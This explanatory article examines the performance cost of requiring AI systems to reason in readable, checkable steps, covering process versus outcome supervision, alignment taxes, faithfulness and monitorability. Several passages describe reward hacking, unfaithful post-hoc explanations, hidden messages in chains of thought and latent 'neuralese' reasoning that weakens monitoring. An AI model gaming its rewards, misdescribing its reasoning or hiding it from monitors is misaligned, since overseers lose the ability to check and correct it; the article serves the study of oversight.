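# The performance cost of requiring AI systems to reason in readable, checkable steps

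## What is required of the system, and how the cost is measured

The performance cost of readable reasoning is the accuracy an AI system loses, or the extra computation it needs, when developers require it to reason in steps people can follow or check, instead of training it only to get right answers. Written reasoning is one of the few places where a person can look for a model's mistakes or misconduct before relying on its output. Developers would have little reason to give up any readability if it had no performance cost. Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 while reporting that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, as Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

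### How a model reasons in text

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual design, it runs a fixed sequence of numerical operations for each token, which limits how much it can work out before producing the next one. Writing down intermediate results loosens that limit because the model can use them as input for later tokens. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought. Researchers first got models to write one with prompts such as "Let's think step by step", and developers now train reasoning models to do it.

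The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a full account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a model that had so far learned only to predict text, and gave it a template with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer (a match with the known solution in mathematics, passed tests in programming) and for keeping to the format. Nothing else counted, so any text at all could stand between the reasoning tags. The training algorithm then compared the attempts at a question with one another, giving attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, an "advantage" of

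*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training made the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 follow the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

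This is reinforcement learning, and in this form it rewards only results, so a chain of thought that switches between languages and reaches the right number gets the same reward as a clear one. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became much longer, but it was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

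Outcome supervision is training that rewards only the final result, while process supervision rewards the individual steps and may also reward the result. When no simple program can do the scoring, developers train a second model to do it. An outcome reward model predicts whether a whole solution ends in the right answer, and a process reward model scores each step. DeepSeek used neither kind for its reasoning tasks because it found that long training teaches a model to exploit the scorer's errors, which is called reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, with step scores, this means learning to write incorrect steps that the scorer rates as correct.

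### Four requirements

A call for "readable, checkable reasoning" may mean any of four things, and there is no reason to expect them to cost the same.

The mildest requirement is that the answer come with a solution others can check, such as a proof or a worked calculation. This constrains what the system produces but not how it reasons, so a model could reason in an unreadable shorthand and write up a clean solution afterwards. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest training one model to reason accurately and another to turn its reasoning into a justification people can read. Their own experiment applied the pressure for legibility to the reasoning itself, and they concede that this may have inflated the cost they measured.

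A stricter requirement is that the reasoning that produced the answer be readable. An explanation written afterwards cannot meet this requirement. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the computation inside the company's Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One path of computation roughly estimated the total while a parallel path determined the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That solution is correct and anyone can check it, but the model had not used it to find the answer. One sum that needs no written working doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a sound solution is not evidence of the reasoning behind it.

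The remaining two requirements concern the training signal. Developers may reward the steps as well as the result, in which case a correct answer still earns some reward even if the scorer rates its steps poorly. Or they may reward the steps instead of the result. A correct answer then earns nothing in itself, and training pushes the model only towards steps whose merit the scorer can recognise in advance. This seems likely to reduce performance wherever good steps are hard to recognise, but it also means the model gains nothing by tampering with the result.

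Neither kind of step reward guarantees readable text, since a scoring model might give high scores to steps in a notation that no person can read. A reward for readability also doesn't have to assess the steps. To fix its model's language mixing, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance and did not measure whether any step was sound.

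### What the basic terms mean, and how they come apart

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability formally, using a prover, the model that writes solutions, and a verifier, the model that judges them. A prover is checkable by a given verifier if two conditions hold, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that for every problem the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that no prover of the same model family, including one trained to deceive, can get an incorrect solution accepted. Real networks satisfy neither condition perfectly, so researchers settle for high rates of correct acceptance and resistance to a limited set of attacks.

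The definition always depends on a verifier, which need not be a person. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The proof is millions of lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every inference. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations confirmed it the day after its release, and that people can hardly read it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. They object to the lack of understanding, which machine checking does not supply.

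Legibility is how well a person or a weaker model can follow a piece of reasoning and spot its errors, but researchers measure different things under that name. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds per solution and measured how often they correctly judged whether it was right. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model score chains of thought from 0 to 4 for whether the user could follow them. Confused or mistaken reasoning can get full marks on this scale, but text in a language other than the user's loses marks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) estimates how useful a model's reasoning is to weaker models. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B got 99.7% of the available marks from Emmons and colleagues but came eleventh of twelve for usefulness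 to weaker models. The two studies used different problems, but a gap that wide suggests they measured different qualities.

Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues separated it from legibility by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. Scrambling the text with a simple code made the legibility score fall sharply. Deleting an important step lowered coverage but often left the remaining text just as easy to follow. Under their rules, even an unreadable chain of thought can have full coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every step.

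A text can be legible and complete and still misdescribe what happened inside the model. Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 is unfaithful. Davies and Bearman list three ways this can happen. The text may rationalise an answer the model has already reached, it may give the network room to compute without describing that computation, or it may carry hidden content in its choice and order of words. Nobody can yet read a network's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly, so every test is indirect.

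Partly for that reason, much recent work aims at monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can differ from faithfulness. In the first study, a model looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal associated with spotting a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 when random signals were suppressed. This is modest evidence that this part of the stated reasoning affected the verdicts. A jury of three language models then graded the analyses with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. The jury was right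 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on the same analyses, so the weakness lay at least partly in the monitor.

Their second study found the opposite pattern. A monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change. However, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor.

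All of this assumes that the model needs to write out its reasoning. Latent reasoning, also called neuralese, is multi-step computation in a network's internal numerical states instead of in text. A related quantity is no-chain-of-thought capability, or how hard a task a model can do when it must answer immediately. As that capability grows, the written reasoning can stay legible while an observer learns less from it, because more of the work may have happened in the internal states.

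### From competitiveness to alignment taxes

Concern about the cost of safety methods predates reasoning models. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judged each proposal by four criteria. Two concerned safety: whether the training objective is one that people would want a system to pursue (outer alignment), and whether the trained system actually pursues it (inner alignment). The other two concerned cost. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger included these two because safety criteria alone would not rule out a useless proposal, such as doing nothing.

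Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides alignment taxes, the additional costs of making a system behave as intended, into three kinds. Performance taxes are losses in what the model can do, development taxes cover researchers' time, computation and human feedback, and time-to-deployment taxes are delays. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, had cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A tax can also be negative, as when people comparing responses to prompts from OpenAI's users preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

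The acceptable tax depends on how the system is used. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market. If AI systems were doing safety research for their own developer, and that work cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to only 11% of that budget.

Research on readable reasoning mostly measures the performance tax. Kirchner and colleagues, citing Leike, use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost when a model is trained to be legible as well as correct, compared with training for correctness alone. Their experiment with grade-school mathematics produced the first figures under that name. Development taxes should also be counted, because paying people to label individual steps is expensive even if the resulting model loses no accuracy.

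### Two ways to state the cost

A performance tax can be stated as the score lost at equal computation, or as the extra computation needed to recover that score. Leike preferred the second measure because extra computation can be converted into money. If a model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its untaxed counterpart, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, although counting only the three extra answers, as in the first case, gives 30%.

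In an example with invented numbers, developers train two copies of a model, one for correctness alone and one for correctness and legibility. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per problem, the first copy scores 90% and the legible copy scores 84%. The legible copy reaches 90% when the limit is raised to 1,500 tokens. Its legibility tax is 6 percentage points of accuracy at the same token limit, or 50% more computation for the same accuracy.

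The two figures measure the same gap, but there is no fixed conversion between them. If the legible copy had needed 10,000 tokens to catch up, the same 6-point gap would have corresponded to 900% more computation. No amount of computation would have closed the gap if the copy's accuracy had levelled off at 88%, so the gap could have been expressed only as a loss of score.

OpenAI uses both measures to describe what it calls a monitorability tax, the extra computation or lost capability that a developer accepts to run a model that is easier to monitor. A developer can run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model can reach comparable capability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. If the developer would otherwise have spent that computation on longer reasoning by the large model, choosing the smaller one means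 accepting a slightly less capable system. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once and did not count the additional waiting time.

### Compared with what?

The same legible model can look like a gain or a loss. The table continues the invented example.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Legible model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training | 70% | 84% | +14 |
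| The same model trained only for correctness | 90% | 84% | −6 |
| The best rival system | 94% | 84% | −10 |
| The same model trained only for correctness, both judged on the intended task | 80% | 83% | +3 |

The legibility tax is measured against the same model trained only for correctness, which is the only baseline that isolates the effect of the requirement. That baseline still depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped their correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, and that they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. Customers care more about how a system compares with its best rival, but that gap also reflects differences in size, data and spending, so a developer who trails by 10 points cannot attribute the whole gap to readability.

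The last row matters most where a reward is easy to game. Tests are a proxy for whether a program works, and a model rewarded for passing them may learn to do so in ways nobody wanted. Part of its 90% then doesn't reflect useful capability, and a requirement that removes that part will lower the test score while improving performance on the task. Rewards for persuasive work have the same weakness. In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval, and ended each round of training once fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct.

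## Theoretical arguments that readable reasoning must cost performance, and the replies

Before anyone had measured a legibility tax, people were already arguing that readable reasoning must reduce performance. The simplest argument is one line of mathematics.

### A smaller set to choose from

Let Π be the set of all policies (ways of responding to problems) that a network could learn, and let *J*(π) be how well policy π does the task. A requirement to reason readably leaves a smaller set, Πᵣ, of policies that satisfy it. Every member of Πᵣ is also a member of Π, so

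max *J*(π) over Πᵣ ≤ max *J*(π) over Π.

The best readable policy may perform as well as the best policy overall, but it cannot perform better. The same limit applies if training rewards readability instead of requiring it. If training maximises *J*(π) + λ*L*(π), where *J* is performance, *L* is legibility and λ is the weight on legibility, the resulting policy can score no higher on *J* than the policy that maximises *J* alone.

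The inequality is certainly true, but it compares the best policies that exist, which training rarely finds. Suppose the best policy overall would score 95% and the best readable one 93%. If training for correctness alone stalls at 80%, while training with the readability requirement reaches 88%, the requirement has improved performance by 8 points and the inequality still holds. Developers also seldom train on *J* itself. They usually train on a stand-in, such as passing tests, and a restriction that stops a model from gaming the stand-in can improve its real work. Whether the requirement lowers or raises performance is therefore an empirical question.

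Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, describe one way the performance cost could be negative. They suppose that the training problems contain a superficial pattern, such as a turn of phrase, that predicts the right answer as well as reasoning does and is much easier to learn. Outcome rewards are the same for both, so the model learns the pattern and fails once the phrasing changes. Training on more problems of the same kind doesn't help, but rewarding the steps does, because the pattern gives an answer without a valid route to it. They come close to assuming this conclusion, because they take for granted that a model using a shortcut can't write steps that score well. A model that guessed the answer and then wrote a plausible derivation would still be rewarded.

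### How much a token can carry

A more specific argument is that text can carry far less information than the vectors inside the network. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. Inside the network, each layer passes a vector of several thousand numbers to the next. If the vector has 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, its raw capacity is 64,000 bits, about 3,900 times that of a token. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might come to surpass people, puts the possible advantage at more than 1,000 times. It compares a model that reasons in text to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to keep writing everything down.

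Comparing raw capacity overstates the gap, mainly because tokens aren't the only channel. Through a mechanism called attention, a network working on one token can use the internal results it computed for earlier tokens, so much of the internal information reaches later tokens anyway. But only the token, not attention, can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, where the network could start working on it afresh.

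The figure of 64,000 bits also counts every possible setting of every number as a distinct message, although a network may respond the same way to slightly different settings. Many intermediate results are also small. A decimal digit needs only about 3.3 bits, so a model doing long multiplication gains little from a channel thousands of times wider. When a result is large, the model can use more tokens to write it.

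The 16.6 bits per token is also an upper limit. Ordinary English is fairly predictable, so a readable token usually carries less than that, and a token of dense private shorthand could carry more than a readable one. Bandwidth therefore creates some pressure away from readable prose, even for a model that still reasons in tokens. But the loss is mostly in speed. The model would need more computation to reach the same accuracy, and its accuracy would suffer if it ran out of room to write.

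In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain removes the bottleneck in March 2027 by feeding the vector from the end of the network back to the beginning, which is a form of neuralese. *AI 2027* suggests that, as of 2025, no leading developer had yet done this in its best models, and guesses that the gain was too small to justify slower training. When a network learns from the sentence "This is an example", it can practise predicting every word at the same time, because all the preceding words are already known. With neuralese, the input at each word includes a vector that the network must first compute at the previous word, so it has to go through the sentence one word at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

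*AI 2027* forecast that neuralese would offer a much better trade-off by April 2027, because techniques would improve and developers would devote a larger share of training to the stages after the initial learning from text. It also allowed for other outcomes. Models might learn to think in efficient artificial languages, or developers might train chains of thought to look nice until models became adept at hiding messages in them. The first systems to automate AI research might also still think in mostly faithful English, which would make misaligned behaviour much easier to notice. The forecast rests on a conjecture about why developers had not yet adopted neuralese, so experiments on latent reasoning are better evidence of how much it would improve performance.

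### Judgments that resist explanation

A strong Go player can often see that a move is good without being able to say why. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, searched through sequences of moves, which anyone can replay. But it also relied on neural networks, trained on a vast number of games, that rated positions without giving reasons. AlphaGo would almost certainly have played worse if it had been limited to moves it could justify by an explicit sequence. If expertise in science or engineering is similar, requiring a stated reason for every step would exclude some of a model's best judgments.

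Hubinger raised this concern about imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of earlier versions of the model. Taken to its limit, the method imitates an enormous tree of people who pass sub-questions to one another. It will produce uncompetitive systems if hard tasks need "intuitive flashes of insight" that such a tree cannot reproduce, but it should do well if a suitably trained person can always break a problem that is too hard into easier ones. Hubinger left open which is true.

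How much a readability requirement reduces performance depends on what it covers. A mathematician may guess a lemma without being able to explain why and then prove it, and readers need only the proof. A model can likewise write in its chain of thought that a substitution looks promising and then try it. This reasoning is readable even though the hunch is unexplained. The requirement reduces performance most where nothing later confirms the hunch, as in choosing which research project to fund. Even there, a supervisor could rely on the model's record of past judgments instead of asking for reasons.

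Requiring reasons can also backfire. A model that has to justify a judgment may give an argument that played no part in reaching it, as Claude did when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. If the supervisor refutes that argument and overrules a correct judgment, the system loses accuracy and the supervisor learns nothing about how the model works.

### The supervisor as a ceiling

A system that may take only steps its supervisor understands and approves would stay near the supervisor's level, much as a gifted chess pupil would if their coach vetoed every move the coach couldn't follow. This limit matters because people want advanced AI largely for what they cannot do themselves. Rewarding results removes the limit, since a program that wins the game or passes the tests earns its reward whether or not anyone understands how.

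One reply is that recognising a good idea is usually easier than having it. Hubinger expected that a model trained for human approval might offer ideas and arguments no person would have thought of, and so outperform a model trained to imitate people. The same training could also reward bad ideas that sound convincing. If their flaws take a long time to emerge, the method will look more competitive than it is. Training on approval of individual steps also gives a model no reason to learn a long-term strategy whose early moves look pointless.

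The supervisor can also have help. In AI safety via debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge. Hubinger cites a proof about a version in which each debater may cross-examine earlier copies of the other. The proof limits the judge to polynomial time, meaning that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Sufficiently strong debaters can still convince this judge of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long just to read, so the judge could not check them alone. Hubinger adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical advantage may be slight.

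Long chains of simple steps are a more familiar way to get past the ceiling. The proof checker Lean has no mathematical insight, but it could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people can hardly read. A supervisor's ability limits how hard each step can be, but many easy steps may lead to a conclusion the supervisor would never have reached. The ceiling is therefore lowest in work that nobody knows how to divide into easy steps.

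### Competition between developers

Even a small loss of performance could be decisive if developers compete. Suppose readable reasoning makes a model 3% less capable. Customers who care only about capability will buy from a developer who drops the requirement, and that developer also gains an advantage in a race to build the most powerful system. Each developer might prefer that all of them keep reasoning readable, but still abandon it for fear that the others will. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accordingly treats a safety proposal as a failure if other AI systems would easily outcompete the resulting system, since a method reduces the danger only if its alignment tax isn't too large.

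This argument can explain why competition would magnify a performance loss, but it cannot establish that there is one. If readable reasoning doesn't reduce performance, competition gives developers no reason to drop it, and if it makes models more reliable, competition favours it. In *AI 2027*, for example, developers had kept to text because the unreadable method was less efficient to train. Even a real performance loss doesn't always decide which developer succeeds. Developers differ in data, talent and computing budgets, any of which can outweigh a 3% loss, and some customers will pay for work they can check. A developer with a lead can give up part of it, and laws or agreements can impose the same requirement on everyone. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows that a leading developer will accept reasoning that is harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that competition was the reason.

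### Reasoning that has to pass through text

The bottleneck behind the bandwidth argument also means that models must write out intermediate steps in long computations. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, information moves only upward through a fixed number of layers. If a computation needs more sequential operations than the layers allow, the model must output an intermediate result as a token and feed it back in at the first layer.

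If each layer of a 100-layer model can perform one operation, a single pass can complete at most 100 operations in sequence. A calculation of 1,000 operations, each of which needs the result of the one before, therefore takes at least ten passes, and the model must write something down after each of the first nine. A model that had to answer immediately would fail, so on such a task written reasoning improves performance rather than reducing it.

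The benefit to an observer is limited, because the model has to write down only nine of the calculation's 999 intermediate results. With 500 layers, it would have to write down only one. Some long calculations can also be done in fewer successive steps. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 additions, but a network that adds them in pairs, then adds the totals in pairs, and so on, needs only ten rounds. How much must appear in text therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

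This argument doesn't require the text to be readable, because a private code would carry the nine results as well as English would. The argument also depends on tokens being the only way to get information back to the model's first layer, and neuralese would provide another.

### Ten steps that must all be right

Another argument is that rewarding steps should make learning easier. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each with two options, and the answer is correct only if all ten choices are right. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences works, so a learner that guesses at random and is told only whether the answer was correct will need 1,024 attempts on average to succeed once. An attempt with nine right choices gets the same zero reward as an attempt with none. If a supervisor marks every step, one attempt is enough to find the correct sequence, because the learner can keep the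 choices marked right and switch the others.

Credit assignment means working out which of many decisions deserve credit or blame for a result. How badly it works with outcome rewards depends on how good the model already is. The table assumes that the model gets each of the ten steps right independently with the same probability, and that it makes 16 attempts, as DeepSeek's model did.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds |
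|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 37% |
| 80% | 11% | 84% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.9% |

When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. When some succeed, outcome rewards still misjudge individual steps, since a failed attempt with nine good steps and one bad one makes all ten less probable. But these errors tend to average out. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, a correct fourth step raises the chance of a reward from zero to 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so correct fourth steps soon show a clearly higher average reward than wrong ones. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, the chance rises only to 0.2%. Step rewards should therefore help most with problems far beyond a model's ability and add little on problems it often solves.

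*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves a general version for learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. If success requires every one of *H* steps to succeed, and the records show only success or failure, there are problems on which the number of attempts any learner needs grows like 2^*H*. To come within one eighth of the best achievable success rate, the bound requires at least 256 recorded attempts for ten steps and about 268 million for thirty. These are worst cases, in which the learner starts out knowing nothing about which steps are good, so a language model already trained on a lot of mathematics is in a better position.

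Seeing whole worked examples helps for a related reason. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) analyzes a learner that tries to reproduce an unknown rule for generating a chain of tokens one at a time. If each example shows only the last token, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the length of the chain, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the kind of rule. If each example shows the whole chain, the number doesn't grow with length, provided the family of possible rules is not too rich. The result is about learning from demonstrations, not from rewards, and its chains are strings of zeros and ones. It supports showing a model the intermediate steps, whether or not a person could read them.

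The extra information requires more labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks regulatory compliance in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Outcome supervision needs one label per case, for the final verdict, while process supervision needs 12, each from a legal expert or a process reward model.

### How much can be recovered from results alone

Step labels are worth paying for only if they add information that results don't already contain. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, results contain almost all the same information. Their learner has a fixed collection of *n* attempts, each with *H* steps. Process supervision reveals the true reward of every step, while outcome supervision reveals only the sum of those rewards for each attempt.

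Their method turns totals into step rewards by splitting the collection in half. It uses one half to find the step-scoring rule whose scores, added up over each attempt, come closest to the recorded totals. It then uses that rule to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and any algorithm designed for process supervision can learn from the result. For example, if the ten-step problem reported how many steps were right, attempts that chose correctly at the fourth step would score one point higher on average than otherwise similar attempts. That difference would reveal the value of the choice without anyone labelling it.

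The theorem bounds how far the learned rule can misjudge a new policy. With total rewards between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≲ √(*H*³ × *C* × log(*N*/δ) / *n*),

where *N* is the number of candidate scoring rules and ≲ hides a constant factor. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and choices, between how often the new policy makes a choice in a situation and how often the recorded attempts did.

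Jia and colleagues' achievement is to define *C* by comparing single choices, whereas an obvious analysis would compare whole attempts. If the choices in the recorded attempts at the ten-step problem were random, a perfect policy would make each right choice twice as often, so *C* would be 2. The same policy would produce the one fully correct sequence 1,024 times as often. A bound based on the second ratio would grow exponentially with the number of steps, but the bound they prove grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of *H*.

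The smaller ratio is enough even though errors in a learned rule's step scores can cancel out. The rule might score one step 0.3 too high and a later step 0.3 too low, so that the totals are right but both scores are wrong. A new policy that took the first step and avoided the second would then look better than it is. The proof rules out large errors of this kind by considering situations that many recorded attempts pass through. What happens after such a situation doesn't depend on how the attempt reached it. If the errors varied between beginnings, they could not all cancel against the same range of endings, and the totals would fit badly. The errors before and after any common situation must therefore be nearly constant across attempts, and good coverage means that the new policy seldom enters situations that are rare in the records.

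Several of the theorem's assumptions fit language models poorly. It requires rewards that add up across steps, while a mathematics problem usually gives a reward only for a fully correct answer. This additive structure is what separates the result from the exponential one that Ren and Xie prove. Assigning the whole reward to the last step would restore it, but the value of that step would then depend on everything written before it, so the situation would have to include the entire text so far. Almost no two attempts would then share a situation, so they would stop crossing. In the ten-step problem, *C* would rise from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token counts as a step and the situation is all the preceding text, their measure of coverage essentially becomes the one for whole attempts.

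"Up to polynomial factors" can also hide a substantial difference. For additive rewards, Ren and Xie found that outcome supervision needs more attempts than process supervision by a factor of *H*, the number of steps, and that no algorithm can avoid this. The increase is roughly tenfold for ten steps and a thousandfold for a thousand.

The theorem also assumes that someone collected the attempts in advance, whereas reasoning models learn from attempts they generate during training. Jia and colleagues left that case open. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with an algorithm that does its own exploration and, under a suitable coverage condition, needs only about *H* times as many attempts as a comparable method with step rewards. The paper also constructs two-step problems on which outcome rewards require exponentially more attempts,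 where the exponent is the number of features that determine the reward. The number of steps alone therefore does not determine whether outcome supervision will work well.

A second result in Jia and colleagues' paper weakens the link between step rewards and readability. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem from a given point, and a 70% chance after taking one particular step. The step's advantage is +0.3, which a program can estimate by having the model finish the problem many times from before and after the step and checking the answers. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding steps by their advantage leads to the same best policy as rewarding results, while rewarding the chance of success after each step (70% here) can lead to a worse one. No person has to understand a step to score it by its advantage, so a developer could make credit assignment easier even if nobody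 can follow the reasoning.

Rewarding a model only for outcomes may also teach it something about steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information theory to show that a model's written thinking must carry information about which steps are valid if the model predicts outcomes accurately, cannot guess them from its input alone, and faces a task in which the outcome depends closely on the steps. When the input offers a shortcut or faulty steps often lead to success, the thinking need not carry this information. Even when it does, the information may not be in a form that a person could use.

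Most of these theorems concern how many examples a learner needs. They don't show that the usual ways of training a network will extract the information in those examples, or how much computation that would take. Jia and colleagues also compare accurate total rewards with accurate step rewards, so their analysis leaves out models that game their tests and models that write bad steps their scorer likes. They conclude that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably reflects the limits of current algorithms rather than a lack of information in the total rewards. If they are right, better training methods could shrink that advantage.

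## Rewarding steps versus rewarding answers: experiments in mathematics

Most experiments that compare step rewards with answer rewards use mathematics, because a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of working. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some test how well a reward model picks out good solutions, while others test what happens to a model trained on the reward model's scores.

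### Labels for answers and labels for steps

Outcome and process reward models are usually language models that read a problem and a solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a process reward model's score for a step as an estimate of the probability that the step is correct, given the question and the steps before it.

The two models learn from different labels. A program labels solutions for the outcome model by comparing each final answer with the known one. For the process model, someone usually has to read each solution and mark where it first goes wrong. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs are left after a cook buys 5 boxes of 12 and uses 18. The right answer is 42, and the solution below reaches it through two mistakes. The scores are invented.

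| Step | Label from the answer | Label from reading the step | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 5 boxes of 12 eggs. | right | right | 0.99 |
| 5 × 12 = 50, so the cook has 50 eggs. | right | wrong | 0.05 |
| 50 − 18 = 42, so 42 eggs are left. | right | wrong | 0.20 |

The multiplication comes out ten too low and the subtraction ten too high, so the errors cancel. If a program checks only the final answer, it marks the whole solution correct, and an outcome reward model trained on that label learns to score bad arithmetic highly.

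To rank solutions, a process reward model's step scores must be combined into a single score for each solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. For the egg problem this gives 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.01, while a sound solution with step scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.96 would get 0.92. Multiplication slightly favours short solutions. Twenty steps scoring 0.98 each would get 0.67, while four steps scoring 0.95 each would get 0.81. Using the lowest step score instead of the product made little difference in the paper's tests.

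Developers can use either reward model for selection, in which another model writes many solutions and the reward model picks the best. Selection doesn't change the model that writes the solutions. Developers can also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where errors in the scores do more damage because training pushes the model towards solutions that the reward model overrates. In selection, these errors matter only if the model happens to write such a solution.

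### Similar answers, sounder steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision. They tested a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Besides counting wrong answers, they measured "trace error", the share of solutions with correct answers in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

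The simplest comparison used no reward model. One version of the language model learned to imitate the worked solutions in the dataset. Another started from a prompt with five worked examples, wrote its own solutions and trained repeatedly on those that reached the right answer. Each then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and gave the most common answer. Other versions used reward models to choose among the 96 solutions, and some of these also used them to choose solutions for further training.

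| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| By imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| By imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| By imitating worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
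| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process-model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Learning from answers alone gave nearly as many right answers as learning from worked solutions, and it needed only a few tokens of human-provided text per question instead of hundreds. But many more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. One solution reached the correct total of 12 face masks after stating that there are "2 days in a day". The trace error rates are imprecise because raters disagreed. The figures in the top two rows would be 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater was enough, so learning from worked solutions has the lower rate in both cases.

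In the lower rows, the outcome reward model reduced reasoning errors about as much as the process reward model, which complicates the case for step labels. Although the outcome model was trained only on final answers, its judgments matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspected that such a model finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer internally. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

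The trained models were also tested without selection, each writing a single solution per problem. The imitation model got 41.1% of the problems wrong. Further training on right-answer solutions reduced this to 35.0%, training on process-model scores to 34.4%, and training on outcome-model scores to 31.2%. Training on step scores therefore worked slightly better than training directly on answers, but its error rate was 3.2 points higher than that of training on the outcome model's scores.

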